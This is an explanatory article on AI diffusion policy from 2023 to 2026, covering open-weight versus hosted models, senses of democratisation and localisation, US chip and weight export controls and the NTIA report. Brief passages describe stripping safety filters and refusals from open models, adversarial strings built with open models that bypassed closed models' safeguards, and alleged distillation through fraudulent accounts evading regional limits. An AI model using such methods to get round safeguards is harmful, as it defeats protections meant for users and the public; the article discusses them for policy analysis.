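# Democratisation and localisation of frontier AI: the policy debate over who may train, serve and use advanced models, 2023 to 2026

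## What diffusion policy decides, and what democratisation and localisation mean

Diffusion policy is the set of laws, licences and company decisions that determine which countries, firms and people can build frontier models, run them for others or use them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Governments, companies and researchers have argued over who should have this access since 2023, mostly under other names. Companies that give their models away talk about openness. Governments that want AI within their own borders talk about sovereignty, and those that want to keep it from rivals talk about export control. People who want AI to spread more widely and people who want to limit its spread have both used the word "diffusion".

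"Democratisation versus localisation" is a label for two families of goals, and hardly anyone uses it as their own slogan. Democratisation means widening who can use AI, develop it, profit from it or take part in governing it. Localisation means keeping models, data or computing within chosen jurisdictions. The goals only partly conflict, since a country that runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines pursues both. Where they do conflict depends a good deal on what a model physically is.

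### What it takes to make a model and to run one

A language model is stored as a file containing a long list of numbers. These numbers are its parameters, and their values after training are its weights. The weights determine what text the model produces in response to the text it receives. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

Training sets a model's weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama models, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The resulting model has a broad command of language and facts but does not yet follow instructions. In post-training, the developer tunes the model on example answers and human preferences so that it follows instructions, and also adds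 tool use and safety measures.

Serving means running the finished model for users. The operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, which compute an answer to each request without changing the weights.

Both activities consume compute, the field's word for chips and for the arithmetic they perform, but in very unequal amounts. For training, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

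*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) explains the factor of six. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about four. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the total Meta reports.

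A second formula relates that figure to hardware. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. Its worked example for NVIDIA's H100 chip assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, half of it achieved. On those assumptions, ten thousand H100s would need about three months to train Llama 3.1 405B. These estimates matter because the EU's AI Act uses a training-compute threshold to identify the models that carry extra duties. The Commission accepts a 30 per cent margin of error in them.

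In newer mixture-of-experts models, only a few of the sub-networks (the "experts") work on any one token, so *ÜberWeb* (2026) puts only the active parameters into the formula. An extreme case is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. K3 is about seven times the size of Llama 3.1 405B but needs roughly a quarter of the arithmetic per token.

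Memory is another matter, because the server has to keep every expert at hand:

memory for weights = parameters × bits per parameter

Storing 2.8 trillion parameters would take 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, but takes 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. The actual download is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists several components, including the attention layers, that Moonshot did not compress to 4 bits.

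vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a widely used open-source serving program, reports that the model barely fits on one NVIDIA server with eight B300 chips and needs at least 16 chips of the B200 generation. These are minimums, because the chips must also hold working memory for every conversation in progress. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 chips or more for efficient service.

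Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for months, while one very expensive server can run a copy. Much of the policy debate depends on this difference. A university or a mid-sized country that has no prospect of training a frontier model may still be able to serve one if someone provides the weights.

### How models travel

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an account or a programming interface. The provider can see and refuse each request. Providers routinely refuse requests based on country. *Beyond Training* (2026) records that OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and that Google lets customers confine processing to chosen regions. It rates such geographical limits as deployable today.

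An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download and run. Moonshot sold K3 only as a hosted service from 16 July 2026 until it published the weights on 27 July. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that anyone with the considerable computing power required could then run the model without dealing with Moonshot.

"Open-weight" is a weaker claim than "open source", though, and the licence can still restrict use. K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models as a service to get a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve months. Interconnected calls that threshold comically low, because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Willison still found seven providers already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

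A developer can also take a middle course between hosting a model and releasing it openly, by giving the weights to selected people. This arrangement is fragile because a file that many outsiders hold is hard to keep secret, even if a contract forbids sharing it. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to academic researchers and others case by case, and within about a week somebody had leaked them to the public.

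Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, offers a partial way around a refusal because it requires only the stronger model's answers, not its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method legitimate and widely used, since developers distil their own models into cheaper versions. The same post accuses three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude, against the company's terms and regional limits. This is one company's account of its competitors, but if it is right, others can copy some of a model's ability through its answers even when the weights never leave the developer's servers.

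Distillation also complicates rules based on compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer need not count the compute used to train the parent model, so the compute counted for a distilled model can be far less than the total used to produce it.

Export control is the main legal tool for stopping frontier AI from spreading across borders. It requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. It suits chips well because they are physical objects with few makers. It suits model weights less well because a file can be copied perfectly and sent abroad in hours. The January 2025 US rule, which ranked countries, tried to cover both chips and weights. Export control is least suited to hosted access, because the model stays in its home country and only text crosses the border.

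### Four meanings of democratisation

People often use "democratisation" to mean different aims. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) identified four senses of the word in AI companies' statements.

Democratising use means making AI easier for many people to use, through lower prices, simpler interfaces or better internet access. Democratising development means letting more people help design and build it. One example is BLOOM, a language model for 46 languages that more than 1,000 volunteers built over a year, with coordination by the start-up Hugging Face and funding from the French government. Democratising profits means distributing the money from AI more widely, through taxes or measures such as the "Windfall Clause", a pledge by a firm to give away part of any profits that reached, say, 1 per cent of world output. Democratising governance means sharing influence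 over whether AI should be built, used and released, and by whom.

These senses of democratisation can conflict. Seger and colleagues describe an AI system for discovering drugs that is useful to a fairly small circle of pharmaceutical researchers and easy to repurpose for finding toxins. If a citizens' assembly voted to restrict access to it, governance would become more democratic, but development would become less so because independent researchers could no longer get the system to study or extend it. The benefits might still spread if a few authorised laboratories used the system and the medicines reached everyone.

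Seger and colleagues put governance first in such cases because, they argue, wider use, development and profit-sharing are good only to the extent that the people affected want them. They call "AI democratisation" a mostly unfortunate term and suggest saying "broad accessibility" when that is all the speaker means.

Many speakers seem to mean no more than that. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) examines 506 papers from leading conferences on language processing and machine learning that use words built on "democra-". Democratisation was a theme in 213 of them, where the word mostly meant easier access or lower cost, and 75 per cent of those 213 papers stated no goal for it. The sample ends in November 2023 and contains only researchers' writing, so it is weak evidence about what ministers or chief executives mean. It still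 suggests caution about claims that a release democratises AI.

Giving precedence to the democratisation of governance leaves open the harder question of who should govern. A frontier model affects people in countries that have no say over the company that made it. Seger and colleagues concede that existing democratic institutions work only within the borders of democratic societies, and they propose international bodies and randomly chosen assemblies, including one drawn from the world's population. Until such a body has power over releases, a democratic decision to restrict a model will usually be made by one country's voters, through their government, on behalf of everyone else. This makes democratisation of governance hard to distinguish from localisation.

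### Three forms of localisation

Localisation also hides different aims, and here the dividing line is which country acts and at whose expense.

Containment is localisation by the source country, where the model or chips come from. That country limits what leaves its territory or reaches foreigners, usually through export controls. Domestic control is localisation by the receiving country, which builds or hosts AI on its own territory under its own law. Inbound restriction is localisation by a country that limits domestic use of foreign models, for instance by barring government offices from running them.

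Domestic control is the hardest of these to define because it comes in degrees. Its advocates usually call it "sovereign AI", which *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines as the ability to govern important AI systems in line with national law while keeping enough operational independence. It ranges from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign suppliers.

Keeping data inside the country achieves much less. *Sovereign AI* (2025) explicitly separates the two and notes that most advanced AI chips are American designs, so a country with local data and servers may still depend on foreign supply. *Beyond Training* adopts three levels from Hawkins and colleagues for testing a claim of sovereignty over compute: the territory where the machines are located, the nationality of the company running them, and the nationality of the chip vendor. A data centre in Nairobi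 that an American cloud company runs on NVIDIA chips is Kenyan only at the level of territory.

A government can also have legal authority over AI infrastructure but lack the engineers to run it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) contrasts legal sovereignty, which depends on jurisdiction and ownership, with operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see, control and reliably run the computing, networks and power supply. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which is about Australia, puts more emphasis on legal authority. It draws on a distinction between capacity (being able to obtain and operate AI) and autonomy (being able to set and enforce the rules for it), and argues that a country can govern AI agents operating in its economy without owning the model behind them. That seems right for rules of conduct, but the power to set rules is less help if the supplier leaves.

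### One hospital, four ways of getting the same model

Suppose a hospital in Nairobi wants a model to summarise patient records and draft referral letters. The model's capabilities stay the same, and only how the hospital gets access to it varies.

| How the model arrives | Who can use it | Who can alter it | Who can serve it to others | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Customers whose country and account the provider accepts | The provider; customers only through the options it offers | The provider, and firms that build on the service under its terms | The provider, its government, or Kenya |
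| Licensed copy in a local data centre | Customers whom the licence covers | The provider, and the licence holder as far as the contract and any technical locks allow | The licence holder, within the contract | The local operator or Kenya directly; the provider and its government through the licence |
| Downloaded weights | Anyone with the hardware, or with a host that has it | Anyone with the skill and compute | Anyone, within the terms of the public licence | Kenya or the local operator; nobody abroad can recall the file |
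| Not at all | Only people elsewhere | Only people elsewhere | Nobody in Kenya | Somebody already has |

As a hosted service, the model is cheap to start with, and the hospital needs no chips of its own. At K3's launch prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, reading a thousand records of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $6. But the hospital depends on the provider continuing to accept Kenyan customers, and on the provider's government continuing to allow it. The June 2026 shutdown, when the US government was deciding who could use hosted frontier models, showed that this permission matters. Processing the records in a nearby region would help with privacy law, but the provider or its government could still cut off access.

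How much control a licensed copy gives the local operator depends on details that a press release would omit. If the operator holds usable weights, it can physically keep the model running through a dispute, though it would then be in breach of contract. If the software needs a fresh key from the provider every month, the arrangement is close to the provider hosting the model itself, even though the copy runs in Kenya. Licensing also creates a risk that the copy leaks, which the provider avoids by hosting the model at home.

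Downloading the weights gives the hospital the most freedom but costs the most. The hospital can adapt the model to Kenyan treatment guidelines and keep every record in the building. It can also remove the safety measures, as can anyone else who downloads the weights. It would need a server with eight of NVIDIA's newest chips and people to run it, so most hospitals would sensibly pay a host instead. A Kenyan host would keep control in the country, while a foreign host would make the hospital dependent again, though less than a hosted service does, because the hospital could switch to another company serving the same weights. A large Kenyan cloud firm that wanted to serve K3 commercially would first need Moonshot's agreement.

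The hospital may lack access to the model for several reasons that look the same to its staff. The maker may not offer the model in Kenya, which is a commercial choice; the maker's government may have refused a licence, which is containment; or Kenya may have banned it, which is inbound restriction. Each calls for a different remedy. The hospital would probably end up with a weaker model, perhaps one distilled from the model it could not get.

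Open weights serve both democratisation and one form of localisation. With a downloaded copy, Kenyan doctors and programmers can use the model and change it without permission from abroad. Kenya also gains domestic control, because the model can run on Kenyan machines under Kenyan law. However, open weights defeat containment, because once the file is public, the source country cannot recall it from Kenya or anywhere else.

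Hosting has nearly the opposite effect. Millions of people can use a model while its weights never leave the provider, so a source government can sincerely favour both wide access and containment. The receiving country gets the benefit of use but little control. A licensed copy falls between these two cases, and how close it is to either depends on the contract.

Even after an open release, the source country keeps some leverage because the weights need chips to run. It can restrict the hardware needed for a model of K3's size, and it can try to prevent the release of the next model. Both measures take effect slowly, because chips already in Nairobi keep working and the released model remains as capable as it was when downloaded. That may be enough for referral letters for many years.

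## 2023 and 2024: the first arguments over open release and border controls

Meta announced its first LLaMA models in February 2023 and limited their release to approved researchers. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes the company describing this release as "further democratizing access" to AI research. In early March, someone leaked a download link on the message board 4chan, giving anyone free access to the most powerful language model that had reached the public so far.

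Stanford researchers had meanwhile built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, but withheld its weights while they talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted the irony that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright while bad actors used the leaked file. It still favoured openness, arguing that earlier open models had so far done more good than harm. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had weighed the risks.

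In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone, including businesses, to download. The licence barred commercial use by companies with over 700 million monthly users. It also barred everyone from using the model's outputs to train other language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, called Meta's "open source" label false and misleading.

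Llama 2 cost far more to train than to run. Training the series took 3.3 million chip-hours, or about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. Running the largest version took two rented chips, at about $4 an hour in total. Once a company could release such models to anyone able to rent the chips, "democratising AI" described a practice that a government might want to encourage or forbid.

### The case for open release, and the replies

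Two papers set out most of the argument. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that openness had served software well but that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to release, at least at first. Elizabeth Seger also led the paper on the four senses of democratisation. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) was more favourable to release. Its 25 authors included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, both of which had an interest in the outcome, though the paper concedes a good deal to the other side.

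One argument for open release is that it increases competition. Few firms can afford to train a large model, but many more can build products if the weights are free. Kapoor and colleagues add that when everyone builds on the same model, all their products share its flaws, and that letting firms customise a model will lead to more varied ones. They do not expect release to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing. Seger and colleagues argue, however, that release can also strengthen the company that does it, because it can easily add outside developers' improvements to its products and recruit developers who already know its tools. Training a frontier model at the time cost $10 million to $100 million in compute, and was projected to reach $1 billion to $10 billion. The competition argument therefore holds for adapting and serving models, but is much weaker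 for training them.

With a model's weights, researchers can examine its internals and repeat an experiment after the provider has retired the hosted version. They can also do work that the provider's filters would block, such as simulating online behaviour, including abuse. But to answer some questions, such as how a bias gets into a model, they need the training data, which most releases of weights leave out.

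Seger and colleagues reply that the access researchers need depends on the kind of research. Hosted access is often enough for testing a model's answers. Alignment research, which tries to make models follow human intentions, usually requires fine-tuning (further training on new examples), which a provider can offer through its interface. Interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, needs the weights themselves, but in 2023 its methods did not yet scale to the largest models, and many academics lacked the hardware to run those models anyway. Seger and colleagues propose special interfaces for researchers, and downloads for vetted groups with a unique fingerprint in each copy. They worry that companies would favour friendly researchers, so they suggest that an independent body decide who gets access. A harder problem is that Meta tried vetted downloads with LLaMA, and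 Seger and colleagues themselves expect leaks to be frequent.

Of the arguments for open release, critics dispute local adaptation the least. Like the Nairobi hospital, banks and other holders of confidential records can keep them private by running their own copy of a model, and developers can tune a model for a language its maker neglected. Kapoor and colleagues note a drawback, which is that developers of open models rarely see how people use them and so lack the feedback that helps hosted models improve. Seger and colleagues agree that open release helps new applications more than it helps safety research or frontier development. They suggest plugins as a substitute, which the model's owner or an auditor would review before publication. A plugin wouldn't give the hospital the same privacy, though, because its records would still go to the provider.

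Supporters of open release also argue that it distributes power. The provider of a closed model decides alone what the model will refuse to do, while people with the weights can set other limits. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI explained why his company had released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by saying, "We trust people, and we trust the community." Seger and colleagues answer that open-source developers are a fairly narrow group by income, culture, gender and geography, so giving them power is different from giving it to the public. Of the four senses of democratisation, they find that release helps development most and governance least, since one company usually makes the decision to release.

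### The case against

Everyone in the debate accepted that nobody can recall a published file. Seger and colleagues point out that this also makes models harder to repair. Users install ordinary software updates because they improve the program, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so the users who most want that ability have a reason to keep the old version. Kapoor and colleagues count irreversibility among the five properties that distinguish open models. But permanence also keeps a model available for research, and how much it matters depends on how much harm the model can do.

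Safeguards on open models are also easy to remove. Anyone could switch off Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code. Fine-tuning can undo a model's trained refusals or add dangerous skills, though adding skills takes more data and expertise. Open weights can also help people attack other companies' models. Researchers used Llama 2 and another open model to generate strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests, and the strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Supporters of open release reply that closed models' safeguards fail too, as those strings showed. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want to compare open models with hosted models based on how well the hosted models' safeguards work in practice. That is the right comparison, but hosted models still have an advantage because their providers can watch for abuse and close accounts.

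A further premise is that release helps attackers more than defenders. In ordinary software, publishing a flaw tends to favour defenders, because attackers would probably have found it anyway and an automatic update can fix it everywhere. Seger and colleagues, following earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, tentatively conclude that releasing advanced AI models will favour attackers, because developers often cannot find the cause of a model's bad behaviour, and their fixes are partial and do not reach every copy. Kapoor and colleagues point out that defenders can use the same models, for example to search more widely for bugs in their own code, and that defenders know their own systems better than attackers do.

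The argument for restriction mostly concerned future models. Seger and colleagues thought that the models available at the time arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. They relied partly on Anthropic's 2023 tests with biosecurity experts, which found effects "likely small today" that might become serious in two to three years. They suggested staged release, in which a developer hosts a small version, watches how people misuse it, then hosts a larger one. If the developer had to keep adding protections between stages, open release would be a mistake, because users could remove them.

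The last premise concerns rival countries. *Geopolitical Considerations* gives the fullest account of it. The chapter is part of a 2024 study, described below, by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. A foreign laboratory that downloads American weights saves the cost of training, so the chips it cannot buy matter less. Its country's military can run the model offline, where the American developer cannot monitor its use. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had already used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build models of similar performance.

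NTIA did not know how much this help added to what those countries could do alone. It also saw a drawback to withholding models, because countries that can get good American open models may make less use of a rival's. The assumption throughout the discussion was that the United States would release the open models. By July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, Americans were downloading a large Chinese open model.

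### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues tried to make the dispute measurable by defining the marginal risk of an open model as the misuse it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. A model that recites facts about a dangerous virus adds little marginal risk if an encyclopaedia has the same facts.

Their method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk that open models add, estimates how easily society could defend against it, and states assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse: biological weapons, cyberattack, disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual sexual images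 and child sexual abuse material. Six were incomplete, so none of those six could establish by itself that open models had increased the danger. Kapoor and colleagues note that this does not make the studies wrong.

The paper examined two cases. Kapoor and colleagues found low marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and no evidence had surfaced of malicious users succeeding with open models. They found considerable risk in fake sexual images of real people, even though Photoshop and simpler face-swapping tools already existed and one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Users could tune open image models to depict a chosen person, non-experts could then use the result, and many of these models ran on a phone or laptop. Because nobody could withdraw the models, the paper recommended acting against the specially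 tuned versions and the platforms that spread the images.

The cyber finding describes early 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The framework also has acknowledged limits. It does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot settle whether to release a model, and it does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

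The choice of baseline is another difficulty. If the test measures only what each release adds to models already public, many small steps can each pass and still add up to a dangerous increase in capability. Fixing the baseline at an earlier date would avoid this, but the test would then count abilities that people already have against a new model.

The idea outlasted most of the evidence, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends comparing a release with existing tools and closed models. It finds that most evaluations still do not do this systematically. It adds that a comparison on release day is not enough, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections, and it proposes new evaluations when predefined triggers occur.

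### Chips, cloud customers and a licensing bill

The US government acted on hardware before it had a view on weights. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, tightened the chip controls it had imposed on China a year earlier. The 2022 rule caught a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so NVIDIA sold China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly. The new rule dropped that second condition and relied chiefly on a score:

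total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The main threshold was a score of 4,800. The H100 and H800 both perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives them a score of about 15,800. A second limit, on performance relative to chip area, caught some smaller chips, and the rule also considered where a buyer's parent company had its headquarters. Unlike the other US proposals in this section, these controls took effect, and later governments revised them several times.

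The chip rules did not stop a Chinese company from downloading Llama 2 or renting the chips it could not buy. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 addressed both gaps cautiously, asking the Commerce Department to study open weights and to propose reporting rules for cloud companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its cloud proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on 29 January 2024. American companies that rent out computing would have to collect every prospective customer's name, address, source of payment, email, telephone number and IP addresses. They would also have to verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who owned at least a quarter of a customer or had substantial control over it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to make the same checks.

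A provider would also have to tell the Commerce Department if it knew a foreign person would use its machines to train a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. "Knowing" included being aware of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid reporting by ignoring signs of such training. The department would later define which models were covered, possibly by the amount of compute used in training.

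The proposed reporting duty would not by itself have stopped anyone from training a model. The proposal also included a power to ban or restrict accounts, but only after an investigation into malicious cyber activity. It exempted the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, a large exemption for a rule about foreign customers.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called customer checks costly, burdensome and ineffective, and asked the government to revise or withdraw the 2021 executive order behind them. Some companies had warned earlier that skilled attackers would evade the checks and honest customers might move to foreign providers. Those objections apply more to cyberattacks than to AI training, because a customer who occupies thousands of chips for months is much harder to overlook than a hacker who rents a small server under a false name for a week.

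The proposal stalled. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order on which the training reports depended. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that no US export control would restrict renting out cloud computing once the government formally rescinded the January 2025 rule on chips and weights. Foreign customers could still train models on rented American computers.

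On 8 May 2024, Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *ENFORCE Act* (2024) with members of both parties. In a statement published by the committee, McCaul argued that BIS could stop chips from reaching China but lacked clear legal authority over AI systems. The bill would have supplied that authority by letting the president require a licence to export a "covered artificial intelligence system". The president could also have required a licence for other activities by Americans, anywhere in the world, that might support the development or use of such a system.

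The definition of an AI system expressly included model weights. A system was "covered" if it performed well, or could foreseeably be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened national security. The examples were making weapons of mass destruction easier to build, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A system that met this test was covered even if it had built-in safeguards. The interim definition set no threshold of size or compute, and the Commerce Department would have had a year to write a final definition.

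McCaul promised that the bill would not affect open-source models. A letter from civil liberties and open-technology groups, published by the ACLU (2024), objected that the Commerce Department could use the bill to "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems, which would also hamper efforts to make those systems more transparent. The bill's wording supported the groups' objection, because the text as introduced did not exempt open-source models, and putting weights on a public website makes them available abroad.

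SIIA (2024), a software industry association, objected that licensing suits AI badly because models constantly learn and adapt. This is wrong about published models, whose weights stay the same until somebody retrains them. Fine-tuning does produce many variants, though, and a regulator would have to decide which of them a licence covers. SIIA's stronger point was that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised Congress, had recommended controls on chips and chipmaking equipment but not on models.

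The committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, the last action recorded in LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. By then the Commerce Department was about to claim power over some model weights under existing law.

### The NTIA report

NTIA conducted the study that Biden had ordered. It examined the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights, and what the government should do about them. The agency asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events, and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) on 30 July.

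NTIA used a marginal-risk test with three conditions. A risk counted only if it was greater for open weights than for closed ones, and greater for these powerful models than for smaller models or other technology such as search engines. For a policy limiting the release of weights, future models also had to add to the risk from models already public, because no rule could recall those. NTIA cautioned that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to release another.

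The NTIA report found that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. An attacker who got help with design from a model would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA was more worried about future models trained on specialised data or better at multi-step reasoning, and about biological design tools, which can produce new information.

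The evidence on cyberattacks was thinner. Free hacking tools had been spreading for years, and attackers might not switch to open models. NTIA thought the largest near-term increase might be in phishing and other forms of deception. It weighed these risks against the benefits for defence. A firm could search its own sensitive data for threats without sending the data to an outside provider, and academics could study flaws in models they could not have built themselves.

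The executive order's definition covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA noted that this threshold was already becoming outdated. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks. Some biological design tools had only hundreds of millions of parameters.

NTIA concluded that the evidence justified neither immediate restrictions on open weights nor a promise never to restrict them. Its *Recommendations* favours monitoring because a ban would cut off much of the research that could show whether a ban was necessary. The agency wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance for each risk, and act when a model crossed one. Possible actions ranged from limiting a model to hosted access to forbidding all public access, and NTIA mentioned export law as one possible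 legal route. It also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

NTIA acknowledged a weakness of monitoring, that proof a model is too dangerous to release may come only after its release. It proposed using closed models as a preview of open ones. If the best closed models gain an ability months or years before open ones do, the government can test for it and decide how to respond in the meantime. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway" and advised the government to keep measuring it.

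The plan is sensible if someone does the measuring and if American law covers the developers who are catching up. NTIA largely conceded that American law is not enough when it wrote that limits on distributing weights depend in significant part on agreement among countries. For example, a US threshold could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3.

The report warned that without such agreement the internet could become a "splinter-net". If one country bans open weights and another allows them, the first has to keep its citizens from downloading files published in the second. Developers usually publish weights on ordinary websites, so the first country would have to block those sites, and the internet would start to divide according to each country's AI policy. NTIA thought that either American openness or American restriction could cause this. It also expected stricter countries to gain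 influence over international standards, because governments looking for a rule to copy could use theirs.

NTIA did not estimate how likely any of this was. It did identify the right mechanism, since a country can keep out a downloadable model only by controlling websites or users. But its example was of other countries blocking models that the United States allowed, whereas the bans proposed in 2026 were American bans on Chinese models.

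The recommendations lost their official backing six months after the report was published, when Trump revoked the order behind it. The monitoring programme had no basis in statute. NTIA's view on published weights lasted longer, since the January 2025 rule controlled certain unpublished weights but not published ones.

### Companies draw their own borders

While governments studied model weights, companies that hosted their own models were already deciding which countries could use them. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that it could not have done so if the groups had been running downloaded copies. NTIA also concluded from the episode that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available.

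OpenAI had never offered its service in mainland China or Hong Kong, but developers there reached it through intermediaries and connections that hid their location. In June 2024 the company warned them that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries and territories from 9 July. Chinese competitors, including Alibaba and Zhipu, quickly offered to move the affected customers to their own models. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said that its service had not changed and that eligible customers in China could still use models running in data centres outside the country. Large companies with Microsoft contracts could therefore keep the access that small developers lost.

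In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its upcoming image-and-text models from the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation. The terms of Llama 3.2, published that September, denied rights in those models to people living in the EU and companies based there, and Meta repeated the exclusion for Llama 4 in 2025. A European company with legal counsel would probably comply, but Meta had no good way to stop an individual who found a copy. The terms restricted European developers but still allowed Europeans to use products that others had built on the models.

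## January 2025: the US rule that ranked countries for chips and model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule. The rule extended US chip controls from a few rival countries to the whole world. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the unpublished weights of the largest models, to any country. Some buyers were exempt from the licence requirement, and most of the others faced limits on quantity.

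The earlier controls were meant to keep hostile militaries from getting even small numbers of chips. The new rule dealt with large clusters in other countries, where a frontier model might be trained or stolen. The bureau cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips they could not get at home. It thought the danger was greater for model weights, because a thief could copy them anywhere instantly.

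The bureau issued the rule without first asking for public comment, as export-control law allows. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, and until 15 January 2026 to meet the hardest security requirements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that the bureau announced two days before the May deadline that it had told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule. The limits described here were therefore never tested in practice.

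### Three groups of countries

The most favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 partners. The partners were Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Finland, Norway, Ireland, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The bureau chose places whose governments had measures against diversion (the resale or smuggling of chips to forbidden users) and whose firms were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Buyers in these countries could generally get chips without a licence once they had certified that they would not use them in certain ways.

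The rule put Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, in its most restricted group. It left the existing strict chip controls on them unchanged, so the bureau would still refuse licences by default.

All other countries fell in between. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts this middle group at about 120 countries. It included India, Brazil, Kenya, Israel and Switzerland. The rule also split the European Union, because only ten of its 27 members were on the partner list. Poland and Portugal were among those left off.

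A company's treatment depended on where it and its ultimate parent were headquartered, as well as on where it was located. An Indian company with a data centre in Frankfurt did not qualify for the German exception. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counted as Chinese.

### From a performance score to a number of chips

The limits used total processing performance, a score from the 2023 chip rule equal to a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The bureau measured a shipment or a data centre by adding up the scores of its chips. An NVIDIA H100 scores about 15,800, so dividing a limit by that figure gives its rough equivalent in H100s.

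| Limit | Total processing performance | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed chips, per middle country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the country gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, start of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
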